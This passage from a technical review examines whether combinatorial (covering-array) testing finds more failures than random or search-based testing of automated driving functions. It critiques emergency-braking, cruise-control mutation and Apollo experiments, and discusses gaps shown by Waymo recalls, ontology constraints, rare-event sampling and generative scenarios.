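A test failed if the car hit something. The crash types distinguish what the car hit and, for pedestrians, whether it struck their front or their side. These are the results for AEB1, with the ten random and the ten search-based suites added up:

| AEB1 | Random (10 suites) | Search-based (10 suites) | Pairwise | Three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 9,780 | 9,957 | 978 | 21,418 |
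| Car ahead | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Pedestrian 1, front | 210 | 1,373 | 12 | 604 |
| Pedestrian 1, side | 166 | 576 | 18 | 999 |
| Pedestrian 2, front | 8 | 9 | 4 | 159 |
| Pedestrian 2, side | 2 | 16 | 2 | 87 |
| All failures | 387 (4.0%) | 1,979 (19.9%) | 36 (3.7%) | 1,851 (8.6%) |

On this prototype, the pairwise suite produced 36 failures, which was no better than random testing, where suites produced between 29 and 52. It did find four of the five crash types, while random suites found 2.8 on average and search-based suites found 3.3. But one search-based suite found all five with 1,005 tests.

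The pairwise suite produced no collisions with the car ahead. It contains every valid pair of values, so no single pair in the model always causes this collision. The three-way suite produced the collision twice, and Klück and colleagues conclude that the crash types are "guaranteed to be covered" at strength 3. That would follow if some triple of values always caused the collision, but they did not check this.

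The size of the suite explains the two collisions just as well. They occurred in 21,418 tests, a rate of one in 10,709, while the random suites had one in 9,780. At the random rate, which is a rough estimate because it comes from a single crash, 21,418 random tests would have an 89% chance of including at least one such collision. A combination of only three values may also be responsible, because a specific triple from variables with about 21 values each would occur equally rarely in random tests. Rerunning the two failing tests with one value changed at a time would show which values matter. Klück and colleagues plan to analyze the triggering combinations and consider it an open question what combination strength driving functions need.

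AEB2 gave combinatorial testing its best result:

| AEB2 | Random (10 suites) | Search-based (10 suites) | Pairwise | Three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 9,780 | 9,417 | 978 | 21,418 |
| Car ahead | 178 | 3,213 | 57 | 1,356 |
| Pedestrian 1, front | 55 | 347 | 3 | 122 |
| Pedestrian 1, side | 108 | 365 | 12 | 96 |
| Pedestrian 2, front | 0 | 0 | 1 | 286 |
| Pedestrian 2, side | 1 | 42 | 4 | 38 |
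| All failures | 342 (3.5%) | 3,967 (42.1%) | 77 (7.9%) | 1,898 (8.9%) |

Here the pairwise suite found all five crash types and had 77 failures, compared with 18 to 49 in each random suite. Both combinatorial suites also found front collisions with pedestrian 2, which never occurred in 19,197 random and search-based tests. The pairwise suite had only one such collision, which could be luck, but the three-way suite had 286, too many to be luck. If these collisions had been as common in the random tests, about 131 would have occurred.

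### Was the random baseline fair?

A gap of 131 to zero is suspiciously large. Klück and colleagues measured that a random suite contained about 80% of all pairs of values. If a typical pair caused the collision, ten random suites would almost certainly have included it. The random suites must therefore have differed systematically from the three-way suite.

One candidate is the number of road users. Klück and colleagues write that they "often" used a uniform distribution for the random values, which leaves open how they drew the rest. If every draw was uniform, removing the invalid tests left a uniform sample of the valid scenarios, nearly all of which are crowded. Pedestrian 2, for example, has seven variables. If each had four possible values, there would be 16,384 ways to include this pedestrian and only one way to leave them out. The same applies to the second and third vehicles, so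 a uniform sample would almost never contain a scenario with few road users.

A covering array must combine the absence of a road user with every value of the other variables, which puts many more scenarios with little traffic into the suite. AEB2 may hit pedestrian 2 mainly when there is little other traffic to make it brake early. If so, the random suites would repeatedly miss the collision because they would all lack the same 20% of pairs.

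This can't be the whole explanation, however. The genetic algorithm chose the type of scenario, including the number of road users, before it filled in the values. None of the 2,400 scenarios in its starting populations for AEB2 led to a front collision with pedestrian 2.

The two combinatorial suites also had different rates of these collisions. The pairwise suite had one, but would have had about 13 at the three-way suite's rate. This may be because of how the tool fills entries that no longer matter for coverage. If it often inserts the same value, and that value happens to be dangerous, one type of crash becomes common for reasons unrelated to strength.

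The AEB2 result is evidence that covering arrays reach parts of the model that other suites miss, but it does not show that they do so because they cover pairs or triples. A better experiment would draw the number of road users and then their values, include random suites of 21,418 tests, and build several covering arrays with different fillers.

### Higher coverage did not mean more failures

Klück and colleagues also measured how many combinations each suite of about 1,000 tests contained. The figures for the random and search-based suites are averages:

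| Suites | Pairs | Triples | 4-way | 5-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-based, AEB1 | 75.7% | 30.2% | 8.9% | 2% |
| Search-based, AEB2 | 74.5% | 29.2% | 8.8% | 2% |
| Random | 79.9% | 34.1% | 10.8% | 3% |
| Pairwise | 100% | 42% | 13% | 4% |

The search-based suites had the lowest coverage and by far the most failures. Once the genetic algorithm finds an easy collision, it keeps producing variations of that collision. On AEB1 these were collisions with pedestrian 1, which left fewer tests for pedestrian 2. This is ideal for a developer who wants one failing test quickly, but the 1,373 front collisions with pedestrian 1 may amount to a single finding for an assessor who wants to know how many different things can go wrong.

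The genetic algorithm was also simple. It rewarded only a low TTC, so a search that also rewarded new types of crash might have found more types. The results varied a lot, from 109 to 661 failures per suite on AEB2.

The pairwise suite's lead over random testing is 20 percentage points for pairs but only 8 for triples and 2 for 4-way combinations. The five-variable model shows why. Suppose a car fails whenever one particular combination of values is present. The chance that a suite of six tests contains that combination depends on the number of values in it:

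| Values needed for the failure | Six-test covering array | Six random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 82% |
| 3 | 69% | 55% |
| 4 | 38% | 32% |
| 5 | 19% | 17% |

The covering array is clearly better than random tests only for failures at or just above its strength. It has little advantage for failures that need more values. It also has little advantage if a failure occurs in a large part of the test space, because random tests will hit that part too.

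The main reservation about the experiment is that it counts crash types, not faults. A single fault in the object detection could cause all four types of pedestrian collision, and two different faults could cause the same type. Some crashes also involve no fault, since no brake can stop a fast car in time when a pedestrian steps out two metres ahead. A test suite with more of these unavoidable collisions will therefore score more "failures". An oracle like the EU formula for avoidable collisions would have removed them.

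Klück and colleagues acknowledge that their input model contains only moving objects and no road layouts, that they did not compare the simulator with reality, and that they tested only two systems. Their data support their conclusion that combinatorial and search-based testing complement each other. They also call both methods generally superior to random testing in detecting crash types and in the probability of a crash. The claim about crash probability does not hold for the pairwise suite on AEB1, where 3.7% of its tests failed, compared with 4.0% of the random tests.

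### Mutation testing of an adaptive cruise control

Nobody knows how many faults a real system contains, so an experiment on one cannot determine what share of them a suite finds. Mutation testing solves this problem by adding the faults deliberately. Engineers make many copies of the system, called mutants, and put one artificial error into each, such as a wrong constant in the calculation of the safe distance. They then run the same suite on every mutant. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test exposes the error. The share of mutants killed is the mutation score:

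mutation score = mutants killed / all mutants

A kill criterion serves as the oracle by defining what counts as exposing an error. Birkemeyer and Schaefer count only safety-critical incidents, so a mutant that merely makes the ride uncomfortable survives. The score also depends on whether the artificial errors resemble real ones. Any suite can easily kill a mutant that brakes far too late on every road. If a mutant's error never affects the car's behaviour, it cannot be killed.

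Birkemeyer and colleagues used mutation testing to compare values drawn at random from a range with fixed values chosen by experts. They tested 50 faulty versions of an adaptive cruise control. YASA generated combinations that covered either each feature once (t = 1) or all pairs of features (t = 2). The expert values and the sub-ranges each gave 7 scenarios for t = 1 and 80 for t = 2, while the full ranges gave 5 and 30. They repeated the random draws ten times.

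They also tried a simple feedback loop. If no object came into the sensor's field of view within the first ten seconds, the program drew new values, up to 50 times. The p-values in the table are the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good:

| Comparison | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranges against expert values | Full ranges better, p = 0.042, large effect | No difference, p = 1.0 |
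| Sub-ranges against expert values | Sub-ranges better, p < 0.069, medium effect | Sub-ranges better, p < 0.005, large effect |
| Full ranges against sub-ranges | Full ranges slightly better, p = 0.3, small effect | Sub-ranges better, p < 0.005, large effect |
| Feedback added to full ranges | Better, p = 0.03, large effect | Slightly better, p = 0.5, small effect |
| Feedback added to sub-ranges | Slightly better, p = 0.4, small effect | No clear difference, p = 0.9 |

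With ten comparisons, one or two p-values can easily fall below the usual limit of 0.05 by chance. Dividing the limit by ten, a common correction, leaves only the two results with p < 0.005. Both concern sub-ranges at t = 2, so the firm finding is that drawing values from combined sub-ranges works better than using fixed values in a pairwise suite of the same size.

The result with p = 1.0 compares 30 scenarios with sampled values to 80 with expert values, and the smaller suite did about as well. A tester with little simulator time could therefore save more than half of it. But the experiment had only ten repetitions, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

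Feedback helped mainly in the smallest suites. This makes sense because one scenario with an empty road wastes a fifth of a five-scenario suite. Feedback added little simulation effort, with a median increase of 1.2% for full ranges and 14% for sub-ranges.

Birkemeyer and colleagues left outliers with scores below 0.5 out of their plots to make the plots easier to read. The other suites, even those with five or seven scenarios, killed at least half of the mutants. Many of the artificial errors could evidently be exposed without rare combinations, so differences between the methods must come from the minority of harder mutants. The outliers would interest a manufacturer, which normally builds only one suite and could end up with one that scores as badly.

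### Seven or eighty scenarios

None of these comparisons includes suites of scenarios chosen purely at random. Birkemeyer and Schaefer added such a baseline in a later study, which again used an adaptive cruise control, with 62 mutants. Every method produced suites of 7 and of 80 scenarios, the sizes of YASA's suites for t = 1 and t = 2. Because the methods involve chance, Birkemeyer and Schaefer averaged over ten versions of most suites.

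Pairwise suites scored better than suites that covered each feature once, and Birkemeyer and Schaefer conclude that higher coverage leads to better suites. But the pairwise suites also had more than eleven times as many scenarios. When random suites were the same size as either type, their median scores were similar to that type's, so most of the improvement probably came from running more tests.

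The random suites' scores varied more than the covering arrays' scores. A random suite sometimes leaves out a whole type of weather or road, which a covering array cannot do. This reliability makes covering arrays useful when a safety argument depends on a single suite, even if the median score is the same. But it is a much weaker advantage than finding faults that random tests miss.

Birkemeyer and Schaefer compared two further methods that select scenarios based on their number of features, a measure of how crowded they are. Distance-based sampling, developed by Kaltenecker and others, varies this number. Selective sampling gives the suite the same mix of simple and complex scenarios as the whole model. Both had median scores similar to those of ordinary coverage, although distance-based sampling did slightly better with seven scenarios.

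Drawing continuous values at random again improved the small suites, and feedback improved them further. In the large suites, random values without feedback had about the same median score as fixed ones, so the earlier advantage at t = 2 did not reappear. That advantage may have depended on sub-ranges, whereas the later study describes drawing from the continuous range.

A suite's mutation score should be compared with that of a random suite of the same size, which Birkemeyer and Schaefer's experiment provides. They mistakenly describe a score of 0.5 as no better than chance. Chance would give 0.5 if the task were to guess whether each mutant was faulty, but all the mutants are faulty, and a suite with no tests scores 0.

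They also recall an earlier experiment in which covering combinations of features reduced the number of scenarios by up to 96% and kept a high mutation score. Most of the scenarios in the big suite were therefore redundant for those mutants, but an equally small suite chosen without a covering array might have scored as well.

All of these results come from one kind of assistance function on motorways. Adaptive cruise control mostly has to react to the vehicle ahead, whereas a driving system at a city junction can fail in many more ways, some of which may depend on unusual combinations.

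### Failures in Apollo

*ComOpT* tested a much larger system, version 6.0 of Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo, on a simulated part of San Francisco. The focus was on planning and control, not on recognising objects in camera images. The tool ran its 15 abstract scenarios in three concrete versions each. It then varied these 45 scenarios by adding vehicles at places where they might collide with the tested car:

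| Scenarios | Total | With any problem | Safety-critical | Performance problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the combinations | 45 | 39 (87%) | 5 (11%) | 39 (87%) |
| With added vehicles | 273 | 243 (89%) | 130 (48%) | 225 (82%) |

"Safety-critical" means a collision or a very small distance. Performance problems include sudden acceleration, wrong routes and ignored traffic signals, although most people would consider running a red light a safety problem. One scenario can have both kinds of problem.

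With a problem rate of 87%, almost any scenario would have revealed a problem. Apollo failed to make simple right turns because it did not change lanes first, and it kept speeding up and slowing down even where no signal required it. Such faults can appear without a rare combination of weather, road and traffic. Some of the problems came from differences between the simulator's map and Apollo's, which is a fault in the test setup.

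The added vehicles made a critical outcome more than four times as likely. This is because the tool repeatedly adjusts each added vehicle's starting position until the vehicle reaches the chosen collision point just before the tested car does. A human driver might not have avoided all of these collisions either.

*ComOpT* has no random baseline. The tool won a 2021 testing competition against more than 110 teams, but the competition judged complete tools, including their search and map software, so the win is only weak evidence about pair coverage. Local search found 130 of the 135 safety-critical cases, starting from 15 different points supplied by combinatorial generation.

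### Ordinary programs and the choice of input model

The evidence from ordinary software is more favourable to combinatorial testing. Wu, Nie and others (2020), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing, random testing and adaptive random testing*, studied 1,683 test settings. Adaptive random testing spreads its random tests as far apart as possible. Klück and colleagues report that combinatorial testing had a better failure detection rate in 98% of the settings. In their abstract, Wu and others claim only that it was no worse than the alternatives in 98% of them, which includes ties.

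Klück and colleagues cite a proof by Arcuri and Briand that random testing can do arbitrarily worse than combinatorial testing when there are constraints between features. Driving models have many constraints, so this may partly explain what happened with pedestrian 2. Klück and colleagues also cite mixed results for search. Petke and others found genetic algorithms competitive only for pairwise testing with few constraints, while Henard and others found that search could handle large product lines and combinatorial tools could not.

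Baumann and colleagues varied the input model, which all these comparisons keep fixed while changing how tests are selected. They used mutation testing on ordinary programs, along with structural coverage, which measures how much of the program's code the tests execute. Their earlier and new experiments both suggest that how engineers reduce the inputs to a few values affects how many faults a combinatorial suite detects. They propose two improvements to this step and expect them to expose more faults without a larger suite.

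The cruise-control experiment also supports this, since it kept the combinations of sub-ranges the same and changed only the values within them. Changing the values had a large effect at t = 2, while replacing the covering array with random scenarios hardly changed the median in the later study. An engineer with limited time may therefore gain more by improving the values in the model than by raising the strength from 2 to 3, but this is a conjecture because the cruise-control studies did not compare the two options directly.

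### Learned driving systems

The emergency brakes and the cruise control are narrow functions, and most of Apollo's reported problems concern planning. A system that learned to drive from data could behave quite differently, because many weak influences can add up to a failure in a neural network. NIST nevertheless lists the comparison by Klück and colleagues among its examples of combinatorial testing for autonomous systems. It also argues that input space coverage may be the only way to judge whether tests of such systems are adequate, because structural coverage does not apply to many learned components. That would make input coverage the best available measure, but an experiment would still be needed to find out whether high coverage exposes a neural network's failures.

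The obvious experiment is to repeat the comparison with a learned planner, using random suites of equal size. Recent studies are similar but have different aims. *Full Coverage Test Cases Generating Method for Automated Driving System* (2026) compares its own method with combinatorial testing, which reached a coverage rate of 86.5%, and random (Monte Carlo) sampling, which reached 84.3%. These rates measure coverage within a logical scenario, so they do not show which method finds more failures.

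Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, ran two learned planners, UniAD and VAD, in a simulator whose images come from a generative model. Such a simulator can invent a collision that could not happen, or ignore part of the request. Asked for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night, it may produce a daytime scene with only cars. *WM-Cov* therefore distinguishes requested conditions from those the simulator realised, and counts a realised condition as valid only if the run is plausible and not a duplicate:

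valid coverage = requested conditions with valid evidence / all requested conditions

Of 360 requested runs, 304 produced fully realised evidence and 56 (16%) produced only partial evidence. In a second set of 80 runs, 74 were fully realised and 6 were partial. A covering array is sensitive to such losses because it contains little redundancy. If the simulator fails to produce the first test of the six-test suite, pair coverage drops from 100% to 87.5%.

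The coverage score in *WM-Cov* is a weighted average of the coverage of single categories and of pairs of categories. *WM-Cov* includes pairs on the grounds that driving failures often arise from context and behaviour together. But the categories include failure modes, and one of the example pairs is behaviour and failure, so a suite that finds more kinds of failure gets a higher coverage score by definition. To test whether coverage predicts failures, researchers would have to compute coverage from the conditions alone and count the failures separately.

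## How a suite with full coverage can miss rare and critical situations

Experiments count the failures that a suite finds, but a safety argument must also account for the failures the suite misses, especially those that are rare on the road and dangerous.

### Rare situations and critical ones

How rare a situation is depends on traffic. Whether it is critical depends on the tested system as well, because a scenario is critical only if the system causes harm in it or comes close to doing so. All four pairings exist:

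| | Not critical | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Following a car at a steady speed in dry weather | The car ahead brakes hard at the end of a queue |
| Rare | A hot-air balloon lands in a field beside the road | Deep water covers one lane of a fast road |

The flooded lane is a real case. In May 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for floodwater too deep to cross. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published the filing as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

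The same situation can be critical for one system and harmless for another. In the emergency-braking experiment, two prototypes went through the same number of random tests, and one hit the car ahead once while the other hit it 178 times. A software update can therefore make a common situation critical even if nothing on the road has changed, so listing unusual situations is not enough to find the critical ones.

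A covering array ignores both how often a situation occurs and how dangerous it is. In the six-test suite for the five-variable model, a hidden pedestrian at night and a visible pedestrian by day each appear in one test. With the made-up frequencies used earlier, the first pair accounts for 2% of encounters and the second for 72%. One test in six is more than eight times the rare pair's share of encounters, and this overrepresentation is why even a small suite contains rare values. But the pair would still get only one test if it were the most dangerous in the model, because the algorithm doesn't take danger into account.

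### From full coverage to "no serious failure remains"

Suppose a suite contains every valid t-way combination and the car passes every test. Does it follow that no serious failure remains? Few testers would put it so bluntly, but Klück and colleagues suggest that combinatorial testing may be the most suitable method for final assessment and certification, because it covers the input space and aims to identify all interaction failures. To get from full coverage to the absence of serious failures, one needs six premises:

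- The ontology holds every relevant factor.
- The constraints exclude only impossible combinations.
- The chosen values stand for their whole ranges.
- Every serious failure needs at most t factors.
- One test per combination is enough, whatever the timing and the other values.
- The simulator and the oracle show the failure when it happens.

If all six are true, the conclusion follows. An assessor who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 53% sure that all six are true. The passed tests therefore prove less than they seem to, but this does not mean the car is 47% likely to be dangerous.

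### Missing factors and the freeway closures

A factor missing from the model still has a value in the simulation, usually the simulator's default. If the model has no variable for roadworks, every test takes place on a clear road, however many tests are generated. Klück and colleagues call the completeness of their input model a significant concern.

Developers can leave gaps because of where they work. According to Kettering University's *Kettering Students' Published Research Identifies Gaps in Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, none of the 33 US cities that had started or committed to testing in 2019 counted as rural. An engineer who models the roads around such a test site could easily leave out an unploughed lane in winter.

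An ontology may need a lot of detail to describe one kind of event, such as a freeway lane closure. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. On 6 November, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

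NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives more detail about similar incidents in the spring. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed the neighbouring lane. The report attributes the incidents to the system failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

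These documents describe what the cars did, not how Waymo had tested them, so they cannot show which concepts its test scenarios lacked, if any. They do show what an ontology would need in order to describe the events:

| Concept or relation | Reason |
|---|---|
| A closure, with its lanes, its start and end, and its working hours | A lane that is open on the map can be closed tonight |
| A row of cones, and the lane it closes | A single cone closes nothing, and a car can fit between two |
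| A sign that closes a ramp | The Phoenix cars passed such signs |
| Another hazard, and its position relative to the closure | Avoiding it can take the car into the closed lane |
| Workers and machines inside the closure | They are what the car could hit |
| A police car that controls traffic | It is an instruction as well as an obstacle |

Some ontologies already contain the objects. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BridgeGen*, a framework that adds search to an ontology, have classes for cones and construction signs. But a class for cones is only a start. A generator could scatter cones along the roadside and record "cones" as covered without ever closing a lane. The ontology also needs a relation and a rule, for example:

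car(c) ∧ coneRow(r) ∧ lane(l) ∧ closes(r, l) → mustNotEnter(c, l)

An engineer could represent this relation in the input model as a variable called "neighbouring lane", with the values "open", "closed by cones" and "closed by police".

An incomplete ontology is defensible when engineers understand the factors it leaves out. They can omit the colour of a parked car if it never affects braking, and they can let one value such as "hidden" stand for a van, a hedge or a bus shelter. They can also use recorded traffic to estimate how often unlisted types occur. But the colour of the parked car might affect a camera-based neural network, and engineers would have to vary it in a test to find out.

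### Constraints that remove real situations

Hao and colleagues add constraints to keep their scenarios realistic. Pedestrians may move only on crosswalks, fog must be thin when the wind is strong, and the road cannot be dry when it rains. These rules describe what usually happens, but people also cross roads elsewhere, sea fog can blow in on a strong wind, and a road is still dry in the first moments of a shower. The crosswalk rule would exclude pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and all workers on freeways.

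Some exclusions are hard to spot. One of their equations calculates the sun's compass direction from its height, so a low sun is always in the same direction. If no road on the map runs in that direction, the car would never drive straight toward a low sun.

Constraints are still needed to exclude nonsense such as traffic lights in the middle of nowhere. This justifies ruling out impossible scenarios, but not unlikely or illegal ones. Engineers can label each constraint by which kind it rules out, then lift those that rule out unlikely or illegal scenarios one at a time and add tests.

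Strength 2 requires few extra tests. A newly allowed value, such as a pedestrian away from any crosswalk, has to appear at least once with each value of every other variable. If no variable has more than ten values and no other constraint interferes, ten tests can do this. It is harder to notice that a rule is about likelihood, since a sentence like "strong wind disperses fog" sounds like a physical law.

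### Narrow bands of failure

Suppose a car's forward sensor covers 30° to each side, and a cyclist approaches from the side at 20 km/h. If both keep a constant speed and are going to collide, the cyclist stays at the same angle from the car's direction of travel until impact. For a car speed of v km/h, this angle is arctan(20/v). At 35 km/h it is 29.7°, just inside the sensor's field of view. Below 34.6 km/h it is more than 30°, and the sensor never detects the cyclist.

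If the input model represents the range from 30 to 60 km/h by the values 35, 45 and 55 km/h, the test suite will always miss this failure, although it affects 15% of the range. The failure occurs at the slowest speeds, which an engineer looking for hard cases might be the least inclined to add.

Suppose the car fails only within a band 2 km/h wide, and that this band is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range. Its lower edge can then be anywhere from 30 to 58 km/h, a span of 28 km/h. The band contains one of the three fixed values only if its lower edge is at most 2 km/h below that value. These positions make up 6 km/h of the span, so the tests miss the band with a probability of 79%.

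Drawing speeds from sub-ranges would help. A speed drawn from 30 to 40 km/h has a 46% chance of exposing the cyclist failure, and five draws raise the chance to 95%. But each of these tests must also include the cyclist, and a small covering array includes few combinations five times.

### Failures with more factors than the strength

The pairwise suite in the emergency-braking experiment covered 13% of the four-way combinations. If exactly one four-way combination triggers a failure, and every combination is equally likely to be the one, the suite has an 87% chance of missing it. If speed is one of the four factors and the failure occurs only within a 2 km/h band, the suite must also test a speed inside that band. The chance of finding the failure is then 0.13 × 0.21, or about 3%.

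A closed lane could easily involve four factors. For example, a car might drive between the cones only if there is an obstacle ahead, a closure on its right, a lorry on its left and a wide gap between the cones. A pairwise suite combines the closure with the obstacle and the closure with the lorry, but not necessarily in the same test. In a test without the lorry, the car moves left and passes.

Many failures have more than one trigger, which improves a low-strength suite's chance of finding them. If any of ten different four-way combinations would set off a failure, and the suite contains each with an independent probability of 13%, it has a 75% chance of containing at least one. The suite mostly misses failures with few triggers, which also tend to occur least often on the road.

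Rare combinations are a bigger concern for a fleet than for a single car. A combination that one car encounters every 30 years occurs every few days among 4,000 cars.

### Timing and the other values

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Whether a test reveals such behaviour depends on how long the bus stays stopped. Suppose a car waits 15 seconds for any bus. It passes a test in which the bus retracts its arm after 10 seconds and fails one in which the bus takes 30, even though both tests contain the same combination of values.

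A later recall also involved timing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. In a model with the values "officer present" and "officer obstructed", a test in which the car cannot see the officer from the start would cover this pair, but a car that has already begun to follow an instruction faces a different problem.

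The other values in a test can also hide a failure. In the six-test suite, the only test with a hidden pedestrian at night uses a child. If the car brakes harder for children than for adults, it may pass this test and still hit an adult in the same place. That failure depends on three factors (night, hidden and adult), but a tester who sees "night, hidden: passed" in a report would not know this.

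Testers can make timing a variable or run each combination several times with different timings. If the car fails at 10% of the possible moments, a single test has a 10% chance of revealing the failure, and 29 tests have a 95% chance. Running a suite of 978 tests 29 times would take about 20 days on one simulator at a minute per test. A manufacturer with many simulators could do this, but it requires more test runs than moving that suite from strength 2 to strength 3, which took 21,418 tests.

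### What the simulator and the oracle show

The November closure incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, according to the Waymo statement in the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). An oracle that checks only for collisions would therefore pass a simulation of these incidents. An oracle that checks minimum time to collision would also pass it, unless the simulation placed a worker or a machine in the car's path. California's regulator nevertheless called the cars an "imminent hazard", because people work in these closure zones.

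A better oracle would fail any car that enters a closed lane, except where entering is justified. A police officer may direct traffic into the lane, and swerving between cones can be the right choice if the alternative is hitting a person. NHTSA's recall report describes the cars as "inappropriately prioritizing" other hazards, which implies that prioritizing them is sometimes appropriate. Someone therefore has to write a rule that lets the oracle compare the danger of entering the lane with the danger of the other hazard.

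A suite could also cover every value of wetness in a simulator and never test the car on a very slippery road. Hao and colleagues give a formula for the friction of a wet road in the CARLA simulator: (1 − wetness)/200 if the wetness is below 40, and 0.6 otherwise. Taken literally, it gives negative friction on most damp roads. They probably mean 1 − wetness/200. Friction would then fall from 1 on a dry road to about 0.8 just below a wetness of 40, drop to 0.6 there, and never go lower. On ice, friction can be about 0.1, and braking from 50 km/h then takes about 98 m, compared with 16 m at a friction of 0.6.

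The EU regulation requires manufacturers to check their simulators against physical tests, but these tests catch errors only in the conditions that testers reproduce on the track. A simulator is most likely to be wrong in the conditions that are hardest to reproduce, such as black ice on a bend or a crowd at night.

### Higher strength for selected variables

A mixed-strength suite could cover every combination of the factors in the closed-lane example. Four variables describe the closure, the obstacle, the traffic on the other side and the gap between the cones. With three values each, they have 81 combinations, and a suite of about a thousand tests can include them all.

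Raising the strength for every variable requires far more tests. If going from strength 3 to 4 enlarged the emergency-braking suite as much as going from 2 to 3 did, strength 4 would take about 470,000 tests, or 11 months on one simulator.

Choosing the gap between cones for the mixed suite is easy after reading the recall report, but it would have been strange before.

### Search around near-failures

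A search can start from the tests the car barely passed and vary them until one fails. Klück and colleagues combine coverage and search to a small extent. Their genetic algorithm discards any starting population that does not use every value in the model at least once. A tester could go further by starting from a covering array and searching around the tests with the smallest safety margins.

This takes more simulator runs, and the runs are harder to spread over many computers because each round depends on the results of the last. It also needs a score that gets gradually worse as the car approaches failure. Time to collision often does this for a pedestrian, but for a closed lane the distance between the car's path and the nearest cone would be more useful. *BridgeGen* lets the tester choose the score, for example the smallest distance to another road user or the car's speed at that moment.

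Some failures occur very close to scenarios that the car handles with a wide safety margin. In the cyclist example, the car at 35 km/h detects the cyclist from far away and can stop comfortably, but at 34 km/h it never brakes. The result at 35 km/h would not lead a search for small margins to test 34 km/h.

Hao and colleagues replace combinatorial testing, which they consider inefficient, with search. They expect their ontology's five layers, which range from the road network to the weather, to ensure broad coverage. But the ontology only determines which scenarios the search can reach. Unless the score rewards variety, the search may use most of its runs on versions of one easy-to-find crash, as happened in the emergency-braking experiment.

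### Sampling rare events

Rare-event sampling estimates how often a system fails, which a covering array cannot do. The best-known form is importance sampling. The tester draws difficult conditions more often than they occur in traffic and then corrects for this. If scenario x has probability p(x) in traffic and the tester draws it with probability q(x), the estimated failure rate after N tests is

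(1/N) · Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the tests that failed

Suppose a car fails whenever night, rain and a hidden pedestrian coincide, which happens in 0.2% of encounters under the made-up frequencies. If the tester draws scenarios as often as they occur in traffic, estimating this failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 50,000 tests. If the tester instead gives each condition a probability of 50%, independently of the others, all three coincide in 12.5% of tests. Each failure then counts as 0.002/0.125 = 0.016 of a failure, and about 700 tests give the same precision.

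The saving depends on a good guess about where the failures are. If the tester makes dry weather more common instead, the failure becomes rarer in the tests than in traffic, and a small sample may contain none. The estimate is then zero, and nothing in the results shows that it is wrong. The method also needs p(x), the frequency of each combination on the road, which is hardest to measure for rare combinations because recordings contain so few examples of them.

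### Additions from crash and incident reports

Incident reports contain factors that nobody had thought to model. The recall report on construction zones, for instance, mentions ramp signs, cones and competing hazards. Engineers can add such factors to the ontology and use YASA to keep a reconstruction of each incident in the suite.

The reports leave out many of the details needed to reconstruct the situations they describe. The construction-zone report, for example, does not give the cars' speeds, the distance between the cones or what the other hazards were, so an engineer without access to Waymo's recordings has to vary all of these.

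Test scenarios should vary the details of an incident even when those details are known. In April the cars passed signs on a ramp, and in May they drove between cones from the next lane. Replaying the April events exactly would reveal little about how a car would handle the May ones. Incident reports are also delayed, because someone has to notice an event and recognise it as a fault before reporting it. If a car drives through a closure at three in the morning and meets nobody, the event may never appear in a public report.

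### Scenarios from generative models

Generative models are a newer source of scenarios. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 31 primary studies and ten surveys on generating test scenarios and found several types:

| Type of model | What it produces | Example in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A scenario file from a description in words | Txt2Sce |
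| Model trained on recorded traffic | New movements of road users | TrafficGen |
| Reinforcement learning | Road users that learn to challenge the tested car | SEAL |
| World model | Video of a traffic scene from text or sensor data | GAIA-1 |

Language models are the most interesting of these for completeness, because they draw on text about far more than driving. In a minute, a language model can propose a hundred objects like the vending machine that a person had to think of for the corner-case ontology. Models trained on recorded traffic are weaker for this purpose because the recordings contain few dangerous events, a problem that Liu and Feng, cited by Zhou and colleagues, call the "curse of rarity".

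Scenarios are easier to generate with a language model than to check. Zhou and colleagues warn that a generated scenario can read well and still include movements that no vehicle could make. For example, a car taking a bend with a radius of 50 m at 100 km/h would have a lateral acceleration of 15 m/s², well above what ordinary tyres allow. A program can reject such a scenario automatically. Judging whether a scenario is relevant is harder, and every earlier review that Zhou and colleagues examined noted the lack of standard metrics for this. Their literature search ended in October 2025, so current language models may make fewer physical errors than the ones they describe.

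There is also no way to calculate what share of all possible unusual situations a language model's scenarios cover. A thousand of them may be versions of a deer on the road. It may be better to use the model to suggest missing concepts and values than to write finished scenarios. Engineers can then check a short list, add the good suggestions to the ontology and use a covering array to combine them with everything else. This keeps the coverage figure meaningful, but only for ideas that the model suggested and the engineers accepted.

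### Monitoring after deployment

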